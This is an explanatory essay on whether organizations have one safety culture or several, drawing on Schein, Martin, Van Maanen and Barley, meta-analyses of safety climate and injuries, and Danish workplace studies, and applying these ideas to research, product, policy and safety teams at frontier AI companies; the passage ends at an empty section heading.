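# One Safety Culture or Many: Subcultures Within Organizations and Frontier AI Companies

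## Safety culture, subcultures and the dispute over how much is shared

Safety culture is the set of assumptions, values and habits that shapes how a group perceives and handles danger. Regulators, accident investigators and managers usually treat it as a property of a whole organization, such as an airline, an oil company or, more recently, a company that develops artificial intelligence. Researchers who study organizations disagree about whether an organization has a single safety culture. Some describe norms that everyone in a firm shares, others describe groups with different norms working side by side, and a third camp finds that agreement varies with the issue.

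### Origin of the term

The term "safety culture" came from the nuclear industry. After the Chernobyl power plant exploded in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting, and its expert panel, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, wrote the summary report that first used the phrase. The IAEA published the report in September 1986, according to the report's later update, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). The panel elaborated on the idea in 1988, but readers still had to interpret the term themselves and had no guidance on how to assess a safety culture. The panel tried to fix both problems in *Safety Culture* (1991).

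The panel defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". It divided the idea into a framework of policy, resources and supervision, for which management is responsible, and the attitude of staff at all levels in responding to that framework. Good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Because nobody can observe an attitude directly, the panel proposed looking for tangible signs of it. It expected everyone in the industry to object that they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions that an organization could use to examine itself. It also conceded that earlier work had produced no consensus on what the term meant.

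The phrase "safety culture" soon spread beyond the nuclear industry. Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, trace it from Chernobyl to the official British inquiries into the King's Cross underground station fire of 1987 and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. In *Talking about safety and culture*, the sociologist Susan Silbey counts more than 2,250 newspaper, magazine and journal articles on safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before and none before 1980. The IAEA's own definition originally covered nuclear plants, but its 2016 wording, reproduced in the ICRP's glossary entry *Safety culture* (2019), covers "protection and safety" in general.

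Definitions of safety culture differ on whose values count. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter in a study of offshore oil and gas, collects several. The American offshore regulator refers to the core values and behaviors "of all members of an organization", which makes agreement part of the definition. Britain's Health and Safety Commission described safety culture in 1993 as the product of "individual and group values", which leaves open whether the groups agree.

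Academic writers divide along similar lines. According to Silbey's *Taming Prometheus* (2009), engineers and management scholars mostly use "safety culture" to mean a stable set of practices common to all members of an organization. Sociologists, including Silbey, object that this picture omits conflicting norms, competing interests and unequal power, and that talk of culture tends to place responsibility on the workers with the least authority. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) places the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who would drop the phrase and speak only of organizational cultures that affect safety, at one end of the range of opinion. At the other end are authors who sell or promote "maturity" ladders, on which a company climbs from a bad safety culture to a good one.

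### Three levels of culture, and climate

Most of these writers take their idea of culture from Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are to an outsider.

The surface level consists of artifacts, which are everything a visitor can see or hear, including buildings, dress, organization charts, ceremonies and people's behavior. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein's example is the pyramid, which the Egyptians built as a tomb and the Maya built as both a tomb and a temple. The next level down consists of espoused values, the reasons and ideals that members state when asked, which may not match what they do. Many American firms preach teamwork but reward individual competitiveness. Engineers in Hewlett-Packard's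 computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead, even though the company was famous for its consensus.

Basic assumptions are the bottom level, and members hold them so firmly that they no longer notice them. Schein describes how an assumption forms. A manager in a young business with falling sales proposes more advertising, which her colleagues at first regard as only her opinion. They try it and sales recover. If the remedy keeps working, the group comes to treat "advertising is good" as a shared value, and later as a fact, forgetting that anybody ever doubted it. An outsider can recognize an assumption by how members react when it is challenged: they refuse to discuss it, or they think the questioner ignorant or insane (Schein, 1983, *Organizational Culture*).

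A case from New York illustrates the levels of culture in safety. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a draft for an IAEA meeting, describes utility workers who took off their safety glasses in manholes on a hot day. Their bare faces are an artifact, and the rule about glasses belongs to the stated values. To uncover the assumptions, a consultant Schein knew would ask a group of workers three questions: what are the important rules of this job, is it ever acceptable to break one, and why is it acceptable then? The third question was the most revealing. In the manholes, the glasses steamed up and the men could not see what they were doing. Such sessions often reveal that workers don't believe in a rule or break it to get the job done.

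Schein insists that a culture must belong to a group. In the 1983 paper, the group's members must have been together long enough to face significant problems, see how their solutions turned out and pass them on to newcomers. Safety is a goal and not a group, so strictly speaking a "safety culture" is the part of a group's assumptions that concerns danger. This leaves open whether to examine the firm, the department, the crew or the profession.

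Safety climate, a narrower idea, is what members of a group say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work. They judge this largely by watching what managers choose when safety and production conflict. If a supervisor praises caution in meetings but then waves a job through to meet a deadline, the crew will conclude that safety has low priority, whatever the written policy. The National Academies chapter takes this account from the psychologist Dov Zohar. Schein treats climate as one of a culture's artifacts, produced by its deeper assumptions.

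Culture and climate also call for different methods. Researchers study culture in depth by spending long periods on site or interviewing groups at length, and they study climate with a questionnaire. Glendon and Stanton describe a questionnaire with 58 items, each on a nine-point scale, and regard such a survey as a snapshot of selected aspects of a culture. They warn that an analyst who pools the scores of all departments has already assumed that the organization has one culture, since pooling hides any differences between departments.

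### Subcultures and occupational communities

A subculture is a group within an organization whose members share norms that differ from those of other groups there. A formal unit, such as a department, is not necessarily a subculture. In *Cultural Organization*, Van Maanen and Barley (1983) require that members interact regularly, see themselves as a distinct group, regard certain problems as common to them all, and routinely act on understandings peculiar to the group. Strangers in an elevator meet almost none of these conditions. If the elevator got stuck, they might begin to develop a small culture, but it would end when they were rescued.

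Hospital X-ray departments are an everyday example of how one department can divide into groups with separate identities and unequal standing. Until the late 1960s, X-ray technologists all did much the same work. Then ultrasound and computerized scanning arrived, and some technologists trained on the new machines. Those who learned ultrasound began calling themselves sonographers instead of X-ray technologists. They came to look down on X-ray work, and the X-ray staff looked down on ultrasound work in return. Physicians added to the division by asking sonographers what an image showed, which they would never have asked an X-ray technologist.

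Van Maanen and Barley suggest picturing each subculture as a small circle that overlaps with others wherever the groups understand things in the same way. The term "organizational culture" is accurate when the circles cluster so tightly that they nearly form one large circle, and it becomes less accurate the farther apart they lie. On this view, how much an organization's members share is a matter of degree and has to be determined case by case.

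Some norms come from outside the organization. An occupational community consists of people in the same line of work, often across many employers, who take their standards from one another. *Occupational Communities* (Van Maanen and Barley, 1982) defines them more fully as people who see themselves as doing the same sort of work, identify with it, hold values that extend beyond the job, and mix their working and social lives. They need not live or work near each other.

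City police officers are a familiar example, which Van Maanen (2010) returned to decades later in *Identity work and control in occupational communities*. Officers recognize one another by their badges, slang and off-duty revolvers, and even on vacation they notice signs of wrongdoing that other people miss. An officer therefore answers both to the department that pays the salary and to fellow officers, who have their own idea of good police work. The two can disagree, and as Van Maanen and Barley put it, "What is deviant organizationally may be occupationally correct".

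Subcultures and occupational communities overlap but are not the same. The sonographers at one hospital can form a subculture there and also belong to an occupational community that includes sonographers at other hospitals. Schein likewise traces some subcultures to occupations, namely those of executives, engineers and operators.

### Three views of how much is shared

In 1987 the organizational researchers Debra Meyerson and Joanne Martin sorted the literature on organizational culture into three views. Martin developed the scheme in her book *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), from which the table below is adapted.

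| View | Who agrees with whom | How words relate to deeds | How researchers treat ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Everyone in the organization agrees | Stated values and daily practice reinforce each other | They exclude it: culture is the part of organizational life that is clear |
| Differentiation | People agree within subcultures, which often conflict | The two sometimes contradict each other, as when managers say one thing and do another | They place it between subcultures, each of which is clear to its own members |
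| Fragmentation | Agreement forms around particular issues and keeps shifting, with no stable consensus in any group | The two are neither clearly consistent nor clearly inconsistent | They put it at the center: ambiguity is the normal condition |

Martin compares an integrated culture to a clearing in the jungle or a monolith, a differentiated culture to islands of clarity in a sea of ambiguity, and a fragmented culture to a web or the jungle itself.

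Schein did not use the manhole crews for this purpose, but they can illustrate what an investigator would look for under each view. An investigator with an integration view would look for what the crew, its foremen and the head office share, perhaps a sincere belief that nobody should get hurt, and would ask whether rules, training and rewards all support it. An investigator with a differentiation view would compare groups. The safety office may have one clear norm (wear the glasses) and the crew another (make sure you can see), each sensible to the people who hold it. An investigator who expected fragmentation would follow individuals from day to day. One worker may side with management about glasses and with the crew about staffing, and may change his mind about the glasses when the weather turns cool.

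The views disagree about what a gap between stated values and practice means, as well as about the number of cultures in a firm. Under integration, such a gap is a flaw in the culture or a sign that it is weak, whereas under differentiation it may mark the border between two groups. Under fragmentation, members may recognize and care about the same issues without any settled agreement on what to do, which differs from a simple lack of culture. Martin considers the views to be lenses that researchers bring to a firm, not facts about it, but many of her colleagues have preferred to look for the one best view. *The Style and Structure of Cultures in Organizations* describes a field in which rival camps dismiss each other's assumptions as unwarranted or foolish.

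Safety researchers have since used the scheme. Richter and Koch applied it to Danish manufacturing in *Integration, differentiation and ambiguity in safety cultures*, studying what hazards, accidents and prevention meant to the people who worked there.

### Four functions at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four types of team matter most here. Research teams design and train the models and look for ways to make them more capable. Product teams turn trained models into products, such as chat assistants and coding tools, and deal with launch dates, prices, reliability and complaints. Some policy staff deal with governments and legislation, while others write the terms that say what users may do with the product. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior,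 study how to make models act as intended, and build safeguards against misuse. Companies divide this work differently, and one person may do more than one kind.

Suppose that a week before an AI company releases a new model, a test gives an unclear sign that the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The safety team has to decide how urgently to raise the result, the researchers have to judge whether the test was sound, the product team has to decide whether the date can move, and the policy team has to establish what the company has already promised governments and the public. If the teams agree on how much doubt should delay a launch, they will take the warning about equally seriously. If they don't, a result that alarms one team may look to another like a routine defect to fix after release. Agreement alone would not make the company careful, because all four teams could share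 a lax standard.

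## The case for one shared safety culture

People who hold the integration view claim that the members of a well-led organization share a few assumptions about what matters most, and that these assumptions determine what people do when goals conflict. They accept that engineers and salespeople in the same company know different things, talk differently and sometimes quarrel. On this view, the four teams at the AI company could argue about whether the cyberattack test was sound and still agree on how much doubt should delay the launch.

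In *Cultures in Organizations*, Martin called this the dominant view among American researchers and managers. She cited a review that had counted almost 200 recent articles on organizational culture, most of which took this view. An early version is Burton Clark's idea of the "organizational saga", a story that members believe with deep emotion and that unites them across internal divisions.

Researchers in this tradition look for consistency between what an organization values, what it does and what its symbols mean. At a company Martin calls OZCO, some employees connected the stated value of equality with profit-sharing, a single cafeteria, casual dress and the custom of answering one's own telephone. Although none of these practices makes people equal, each makes the others more believable.

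### How founders and leaders spread their assumptions

Founders have an advantage in shaping a company's culture because they are there first. *Cultures in Organizations* describes a company that Schein studied and called Action, whose founder, "Murphy", had firm ideas about creativity and decisions. Murphy put his engineers in cubicles instead of offices with doors, kept private dining rooms and personal parking spaces to a minimum, and provided many conference rooms with kitchens attached, so that people would meet and talk. New engineers could learn much of what he believed from this layout. Those who enjoyed working this way came to feel like members of a family, with Murphy as its demanding but supportive father.

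Hiring and turnover also do much to shape a shared safety culture. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019), a review that pooled 136 studies, draws on the attraction-selection-attrition model, in which people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations choose among them, and those who fit badly tend to leave. If careful people gather, they reinforce one another's habits and correct one another's lapses. The same process can work against safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) suggests that thrill-seekers may be drawn to high-risk jobs, and that companies that employ many of them may make riskier decisions as a result.

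Promotions show employees which behavior helps them advance. Suppose one plant manager stops a production line because a gauge seems unreliable, while another keeps a similar line running and meets the target. Other managers will infer which choice the company rewards from which of the two is promoted, and safety messages will not change that conclusion.

Smaller decisions matter too. Zohar and Luria (2005) argue that the policies a company follows in practice show its true priorities better than those it declares. If so, when a company describes its culture as "safety-first", as Anthropic does, employees will believe it only as far as daily decisions support it.

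In a large firm most employees never watch the chief executive decide anything, so they rely on stories. In a well-known one from IBM, Lucille Berger, a 22-year-old guard, had orders to admit only people with a green badge to a secure area. Watson, the company's president, was wearing an orange badge when he walked up with his entourage. Trembling, she told him that he could not enter. Someone hissed, "Don't you know who he is?", but Watson raised his hand for silence, and one of his party went to fetch the right badge. An integration researcher would take the moral to be that the rules apply to everybody, which employees who never met Watson could learn from the story.

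A crisis tests a leader's priorities harder, because people can then see what the safe choice sacrifices. After a serious accident, one leader may halt production, publish what went wrong and protect the person who reported it, while another may look for someone to blame, which teaches everyone else to keep quiet. Employees watch closely then, and what they see may affect them more than years of training. If the leader's way of handling trouble keeps working, people come to take it for granted, like the advertising in Schein's example. Newcomers then learn it as the way things are done, and it can continue after the leader has left.

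### Five sources of organization-wide unity

Even without a strong founder, five things can give the members of an organization common ground across departments and ranks.

1. National culture. People who grew up in the same country share a language, social conventions and many basic values before they are hired. This unites a workforce only if most of it comes from one place.
2. Common management. Everyone works under the same senior managers, and can observe how they behave and whom they promote.
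3. Formal structure and rules. Members have to deal with the same organization chart, operating procedures and management system, whether or not they like them.
4. Stated values. A published list of values gives people a common standard to appeal to, provided that they know what is on it, which is not always the case.
5. Remembered crises. A disaster or near-disaster becomes something that everyone can refer to. The *Alexander Kielland*, a Norwegian oil rig, capsized in 1980, and people in the country's petroleum industry still invoke it when they discuss safety.

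These sources differ in how much they can support the integration view. National culture and the memory of a famous accident extend well beyond one company, so they may unite its staff without distinguishing them from a competitor's. Management, rules and stated values belong to the company, and its leaders control them. This may help explain why the integration view appeals to executives, since it implies that they can change the culture.

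All five also give people something in common to react to, but they don't guarantee that people will react the same way. Two departments can remember the same explosion and disagree about its cause. The integration view requires agreement at the deeper level of basic assumptions.

### Why safety may need a common priority

An accident can begin in one department and injure people in another, so each department depends on the caution of departments it cannot supervise. For example, if a purchasing office buys a cheaper bolt and a maintenance team postpones an inspection, the bolt can fail during a night shift whose members did everything correctly. Departments can differ in many other ways, such as dress, without harming anyone.

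One careless department can greatly reduce the number of warnings that reach someone who can stop the work. Suppose that a warning must pass through five departments to reach that person, and that each department independently passes on 95 percent of the warnings it receives. About 77 percent will arrive (0.95⁵). If one department passes on only half, about 41 percent will arrive, even if the other four still pass on 95 percent.

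People also need to predict how others will treat a warning. Suppose a technician sees an odd instrument reading that is probably harmless. If she expects the planners to treat her report as a nuisance, she may wait until she is certain, and by then it may be too late. Or she may exaggerate to get their attention, and they will learn to discount what she says. If she knows they give safety the same priority she does, she can report the reading and say how unsure she is. Part of the value of a shared priority comes from everyone sharing it, much as driving on the same side of the road matters more than which side it is. Written procedures help, but they can't cover every odd reading.

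This is probably the best argument for the integration view, and it requires less agreement than the view's critics sometimes suppose. People must agree on how safety ranks against cost and speed, and know that others agree, but they need not share technical opinions, tastes or loyalties. However, the argument shows only that a common priority would be useful, not that any given company has one.

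### Safety climate and injuries

If shared priorities protect people, organizations whose members say that safety counts should have fewer accidents. The best-known test of this is a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier research, by Christian and colleagues. They gathered 90 studies of workplace safety, some of which compared safety climate with accidents and injuries, and separated the results by the level at which the original researchers had measured climate. In the table, a negative correlation means that a better climate went with fewer accidents and injuries. The correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the measures.

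| Where researchers measured climate | Number of results pooled | Total sample | Correlation with accidents and injuries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 27 | 27,639 people | −.14 | −.17 to −.11 |
| Work groups | 7 | 231 groups | −.38 | −.51 to −.26 |
| Whole organizations | 6 | 190 organizations | −.39 | −.52 to −.26 |

Only the last row, which compares organizations, supports the integration view directly. The first row relates individuals' opinions of their workplace to their own accidents, and the second compares work groups. The correlation of −.39 between organizations is moderate. Squared, it implies that differences in climate are associated with about 15 percent of the variation in accidents between organizations, compared with 2 percent for individuals.

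Of the 13 results for groups and organizations combined, 11 used medical or official accident records. These gave a stronger correlation between climate and injuries (−.42) than the two that relied on employees' own reports (−.21), so the link does not seem to arise merely because unhappy employees complain about both.

However, the correlations with accidents are nearly identical for work groups and whole organizations, so they don't suggest that a company-wide climate protects people better than a good climate in their own crew. A company's average climate could track its accident rate even if its crews had different climates. For safe behavior, the correlation was lower for whole organizations (.38) than for work groups (.49), but the difference was not statistically significant.

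Some of the organizations were also small. One sample consisted of eight Finnish sawmills, plywood factories and parquet factories. People at a single sawmill have far more in common than the staff of a multinational company, so a finding about sawmills may not apply to such a company.

It is also unclear whether climate affects accidents or accidents affect climate. Many studies compare employees' current views of climate with past injuries. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore used only studies in which it was known which was measured first. A group's climate predicted its later injuries (−.24, from 11 results), but earlier injuries predicted climate slightly better (−.29, from 10 results). People appear to revise their opinion of a workplace after someone gets hurt there, which fits the idea that crises shape culture. Some of the correlation in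 other studies may therefore reflect the effect of accidents on climate. These figures test the integration view less directly than the last row of the table does, because Beus and colleagues counted any group, from a crew to a company, as an "organization".

### Whether researchers find the unity they look for

In *Cultures in Organizations*, Martin objects that integration researchers tend to select evidence of agreement. A researcher who defines culture as what all members share will record the shared stories and rituals and treat disagreement as something other than culture. Martin also criticizes her own work on these grounds. She and three colleagues once analyzed seven stories that circulate in many organizations, including the one about Watson's badge, and assumed that each had a single meaning, the one that suited top management.

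The badge story can easily be read another way. Berger was trembling, and Watson's companions were horrified that she had stopped him. An employee might conclude that everyone at IBM except the president expected him to be above the rules. Martin and her colleagues also found versions of the story in organizations large and small, public and private, so it is weak evidence of anything special about IBM.

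Martin also finds Schein's emphasis on basic assumptions "somewhat tautological". Schein holds that people take such assumptions so much for granted that they vary little within a group. A researcher who counts only such beliefs as culture is bound to find agreement, however much members disagree about other things.

Her most telling example is a firm she calls GEM Co. Three studies of the firm defined culture as what members share, and each described a unified culture, but the cultures they described were different. One analyzed annual reports and found that GEM Co. expressed less concern for its employees than other large companies did, and more for profits and products. Another examined stories, rituals and jargon and found the theme that people were the company's most important asset. The third looked for deeper assumptions and found several, including equality, reaching truth through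 confrontation and protecting women.

The statistical evidence has a similar weakness. Christian and colleagues counted a result as describing a group or an organization only if the original study showed that members' answers agreed closely enough to average, or if it used a measure of the group as a whole, such as a supervisor's rating. The rule is sensible, because an average of people who disagree may not describe any of them. But it excluded organizations whose surveyed members disagreed, so the correlation of −.39 cannot show how common it is for an organization to have one climate.

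Defenders of the integration view can reply that researchers can study leaders' influence without interpreting stories. They can record how often senior managers visit a site, what they spend on training and what they reward, then compare the results with injury records that someone else keeps. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by the research institute RAND Europe, covers 80 studies of this general kind. In those studies, organizations tended to have fewer injuries and stronger safety cultures when senior managers set clear safety goals, visited sites, monitored safety measures and encouraged open reporting. Overconfident, disengaged or heavily production-minded leaders tended to have more incidents.

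Beus and colleagues similarly found that, among the aspects of climate they examined, employees' belief that management was committed to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries (−.30, from 10 results). It was also the only aspect whose link with later injuries was consistent across settings.

The reply is reasonable but limited, because most of the studies in the Lloyd's Register Foundation review are correlational. Having few accidents may help a firm attract attentive managers or give its managers more time for site visits. Injury records can also be misleading. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses in American workplaces go unreported. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review warns that some pay schemes may encourage underreporting, so a fall in recorded injuries under a new chief executive may partly reflect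 less reporting.

A chief executive can also influence every department without bringing them into agreement, because that influence may be much stronger in some departments than in others. When He and colleagues compared the factors associated with safety climate, leadership and the general climate of the organization both mattered, but personal interactions at work, including the quality of employees' relationships with their own supervisors, had the strongest associations. Those relationships can differ a great deal between two crews in the same building under the same chief executive.

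## The case for several safety cultures in one firm

If two crews in the same building can have very different relationships with their supervisors, they can also develop different norms about danger. Supporters of the differentiation view consider this normal in any firm above a certain size, even if its employees have some things in common. They expect people to agree about danger mainly within a trade, rank or department.

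### How subcultures form

People who do the same work meet the same problems and find answers together. A maintenance crew learns which valve sticks and which alarm is usually false, while the planners in the office have no reason to learn either. Some kinds of work bind people more tightly than others. Van Maanen and Barley, who drew on close studies of many occupations, considered danger one of the main causes. Ironworkers who walk on open girders hundreds of feet above the ground think only other ironworkers can appreciate how they cope. Responsibility for other people's lives has a similar effect. Locomotive engineers feel set apart from other workers because the safety of the train and its passengers depends on them. If this is right, subcultures should be especially strong in hazardous jobs, where safety managers most want everyone to agree.

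Shared training teaches people to notice the same things. A mechanic can recognize worn ignition parts from a sound that the car's owner hears only as a strange puttering. Training also creates loyalty, especially when it is long, harsh and isolated. Police recruits rely on one another to get through the academy, and they come out with similar values.

Expertise can protect a group's norms from managers. When a Scottish firm installed computers, its programmers developed customs that clashed with those of its managers and production staff. The firm tolerated these customs for years because it needed the programmers' knowledge, which nobody else could understand.

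Rank creates further divisions. Schein's *Three Cultures of Management* describes how first-line supervisors find ways of handling subordinates that work, come to take these methods for granted, and teach them to newly promoted supervisors. Middle managers do the same at their own level. Ranks, shifts and departments also receive different information. For example, the night shift may see a pump fail, while the day shift finds it already repaired and the finance department sees only the bill.

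A company has the least control over standards that its employees take from people outside it. Van Maanen and Barley imagine Charlie, who repairs cars at Joe's Garage. Researchers who study organizations usually call him an employee, who gets ahead by promotion. Those who study occupations at close quarters call him a mechanic, who gets ahead by becoming better at repairing cars, as judged by other mechanics. If Joe offers a bonus for faster brake jobs, Charlie may care more about what another mechanic would think of the brakes than about the bonus.

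Such loyalties need not set people against their employer. Some engineers admire projects that only large companies have the money to pursue. According to Van Maanen and Barley, conflict arises when managers use their authority to impose tasks or standards that members of the occupation think wrong. Seniority also matters, since senior accountants in a corporation can largely follow their profession's standards, while junior ones may spend their days on regimented bookkeeping that they look down on.

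Some subcultures are not based on an occupational community. In one study, secretaries and office workers had a distinct culture at work, but they did not value it, and it consisted of little more than resistance to the way managers ran the office. Better management might dissolve such a subculture, but it would probably have less effect on one that gets its standards from a profession.

### Operators, engineers and executives

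Schein's work on founders supports the integration view, but he also proposed one of the best-known schemes for dividing a firm into subcultures. He expects to find three groups in every organization. Operators do its basic work, whether in a factory, a cockpit or a sales office. Engineers design the technology, and Schein counts the designers of computer and financial systems among them. Executives are the chief executive and the people who report directly to them.

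| | Operators | Engineers | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Success depends on their skill, trust and teamwork | They make mistakes, so a good design needs as few of them as possible | They are a resource and a cost, and they tell the boss what he or she wants to hear |
| Machines and systems | No design or rule covers everything, so operators must be ready to improvise | The ideal machine is elegant and precise and runs by itself | The whole organization should run like a well-oiled machine |
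| Money | Pay and targets often fail to reward the teamwork that the job needs | A permanent and safe solution is worth paying for | Without financial survival and growth, nothing else is possible |
| Source of the outlook | Experience in a particular workplace | Education and a worldwide profession | The pressures of a job that is similar in every company |

Operators and engineers both care about safety but pursue it differently. Engineers build it into the design. Schein illustrates this outlook with an Egyptian airline pilot who preferred American planes to Russian ones because the American planes had three backup systems instead of one or two. Schein classes pilots as operators, so the example shows that operators can share the engineers' outlook. He also overheard two engineers agree during a landing at Seattle that the plane did not need its crew. Operators learn from experience that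 events eventually depart from the plan and that rules and hierarchy can then get in the way, so they rely on colleagues who know the equipment and talk to one another.

Executives develop their outlook as they are promoted. A first-line supervisor knows the people who do the work and depends on them. After a few promotions, the same person manages other managers, cannot know everyone by name, and has to rely on reports and control systems. At the top, that person is under pressure from shareholders and financial markets to produce results. Schein applies this mainly to chief executives who have been promoted through the ranks. Founders often keep a broader focus, which is one reason a company may change when its founder leaves.

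Research on nuclear plants by John Carroll and Constance Perin, which Schein cites, found all three outlooks. The operators understood how the systems depended on one another and devised their own ways to improve them. Their plans often required money for training and redesign, and sometimes required bending formal rules. Engineers looked for standard solutions that needed no human intervention, and executives looked at the cost. Often the plants changed nothing and kept less effective practices.

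Schein uses a case from a study by Robert Thomas, the purchase of automatic machine tools, to show what can happen to a proposal as it passes between the groups. The engineers who thought of it wanted a chance to do some "real engineering", and they and the suppliers based their case on technical elegance. Middle managers would not send the proposal up until it showed how the machines would save money by cutting labor. No accurate figures existed, so the team more or less invented some. Then the union heard about the plan and refused to cooperate unless management promised to keep and retrain every operator, and management agreed. The machines were much less effective and more costly than promised, and the engineers felt that others had ruined their idea.

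Each group in this story asked for what it was supposed to care about, and the executives still approved a purchase based on numbers that meant little, without anyone needing to be careless or malicious. A proposal to improve safety could change in the same way. If an operator's worry about a confusing control panel has to be turned into an estimate of savings before it reaches the executives, they will learn what someone guesses the change would save, but perhaps not why the panel is dangerous.

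In another of Schein's cases, managers misread good news. A team designing a new car at a large auto company worked with MIT researchers to build trust among its members and across ranks. Engineers there traditionally kept quiet about a design problem until they had solved it. The team's engineers began to report problems at once, because one change could cause several others. A new chassis might add weight, which might require different tires, which might make the car noisier.

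As the early reports piled up, higher management concluded that the team was "out of control" and ordered it to restore order. The team kept using its new method, expecting the results to justify it, and finished the design well ahead of schedule and at considerably lower cost. Managers then took credit for bringing the team under control. They disbanded it, and the company later encouraged several of its members and leaders to take early retirement during a general downsizing.

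The managers' mistake is easy to make, because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as on the number of problems. Suppose a design has 100 faults and engineers report 20 percent of them early, so managers see 20 reports. If the team reduces the faults to 80 but reports 60 percent of them early, managers will see 48 reports, even though the design has improved. A safety department that encourages people to report near-misses has the same problem with executives who read only the totals.

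Schein's scheme is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of what most firms are like. He chose his cases to explain why organizations fail to learn, so they cannot show how often the groups work well together. He acknowledges that in many industries the three groups' needs are compatible enough to prevent trouble until technology or markets change drastically. He also finds the operators hardest to describe, because their culture develops locally. A large company may have a dozen operator cultures, some of which may have little in common.

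### Why groups hold different facts

Groups may also disagree because they know different things. Barry Turner and Nick Pidgeon, who studied how disasters develop, used the term "variable disjunction of information" for situations in which several parties are handling the same problem but cannot all get exactly the same information about it, so each forms its own interpretation.

The AI company with the unclear cyberattack test would be in this position. The safety team would have seen the test, including the attempts that nearly succeeded. The researchers would know that an earlier version of the test had given false alarms. The product team would know which customers were waiting for the model, and the policy team would know exactly what the company had promised a government. A meeting would help, but the teams couldn't share everything in an hour, and each would have to guess which of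 its facts the others needed.

Pressure from managers can widen the gap. In Schein's article, an insurance company hired a manager to replace its paper files with a computer system by a fixed date. Other managers insisted that employees keep up with all their daily work while they learned the system. The employees took shortcuts, learned only the basics, and in some cases exaggerated how much they had stopped using paper. The new manager, relying on partial and incorrect information, announced that the system was in place on schedule and received public credit. The employees using the system knew that productivity was lower than before, but those judging the project did not.

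Sometimes a person fails to take in a warning because it comes from someone of lower rank. Schein recounts an airline crash in which the flight engineer shouted for several minutes that the plane was running out of fuel, while the captain circled and tried to fix the landing gear. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulator, pilots responded only if the person shouting was a pilot of equal or higher rank. Extra warning lights would not have solved the problem, because pilots could dismiss them as faulty.

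When two departments disagree about a risk, an observer should check what each of them knows before deciding that they have different norms. If the disagreement disappears once both have the same facts, they disagreed because they had different information. If it persists, they probably have different norms. The two causes are hard to separate because norms affect what people pass on. A department that treats warnings as a nuisance will receive fewer of them, and will then have less reason to change its mind.

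### Studies of Danish factories and building sites

Richter and Koch studied Danish manufacturing through ethnography, observing people at work and talking to them at length. They concluded that it is usually necessary to distinguish several safety cultures on the shop floor and in other parts of a firm. In the case they describe most fully, they found three, which they called Production, Welfare and Master.

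People in the Production culture accepted risk as part of the job and believed that skillful workers were not in danger. People in the other two cultures considered risk unacceptable. Those in the Welfare culture tried to prevent accidents, while those in the Master culture mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. The same safety campaign could therefore fail for different reasons. For example, a poster that urges people to take care may not worry a worker who believes that accidents happen to the unskilled. The researchers also found some elements common to all three cultures and some ambiguity within them.

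*Nye ledelsesformer, sikkerhedskultur og forebyggelse af ulykker* (Richter, 2001), a longer report, describes what seems to be the fieldwork behind this article. It covers three medium-sized manufacturers under invented names and distinguishes ten safety cultures among them. These included a "daredevil" culture and a "policeman" culture at a firm called Blå Vogn, and a "trench" culture at another firm. All three firms obeyed the law on how to organize safety work, and their accident rates were about average for their industries. An inspector who looked only at the paperwork and the accident rates might have missed the differences between these cultures.

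Richter traces the cultures partly to conditions inside each firm, such as how finely it divided the work, whether employees had a tradition of taking part in decisions, and what the work meant to them. Professional networks and other organizations outside the firm also contributed. This fits Van Maanen and Barley's account. But top managers, supervisors and machine operators could share a culture, or parts of one, and one person could belong to several. That is harder to reconcile with Schein's scheme, in which a person's position largely determines their outlook. It also means a firm cannot find its safety cultures simply by comparing departments.

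The Danish project also tried to use these differences. In two of the firms, groups of managers and employees with different views of risk analyzed hazards together and drew up plans to prevent accidents. They questioned some common beliefs, such as that safe machines remove all risk, or that nobody can stop operators from doing stupid things. Accidents fell in both firms during the project, which Richter describes only as a direct or perhaps indirect result. Both firms were also changing their management and the way they organized work, so the project may not have caused the drop.

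Construction offers further examples, since people from many trades and ranks work on one site. *What do You Mean by Safety?* (Nicolini, Gherardi and Odella, 1998) examined conflicting views within a construction firm about what causes accidents and how to manage safety. Such conflicts matter because how people explain an accident usually affects the remedy they favor. After a fall from a scaffold, for instance, someone who blames the schedule will want to change the plan, while someone who blames inattention will want more training or closer supervision.

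Even a single trade can contain several cultures. The main case in *From crew to country?* (2013) is a crew of 28 Danish carpenters doing renovation work. A researcher followed them for about ten full working days over a longer period, and the project also interviewed foremen, master carpenters and others. All the carpenters shared a culture of pride in their work. Within it, the study distinguished four overlapping cultures, concerned with craft mastery, rules, drawings and plans, and ties between workmates. Views of risk and prevention also varied by time, place and person.

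*The social construction of safety* compared three groups of field staff at a single site of a large gas distribution company. The groups were similarly close to the hazards but differed in job and rank. The study analyzed how members talked about safety in individual interviews. It found that all three groups began from the same basic idea of safety but developed it differently, depending on their work and their position in the company. A difference in exposure to danger could not easily explain this result. The study also suggests that integration and differentiation can both be right about the same workplace, with people agreeing on the general idea of safety but disagreeing on what it requires.

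### Biologists and chemists at one university

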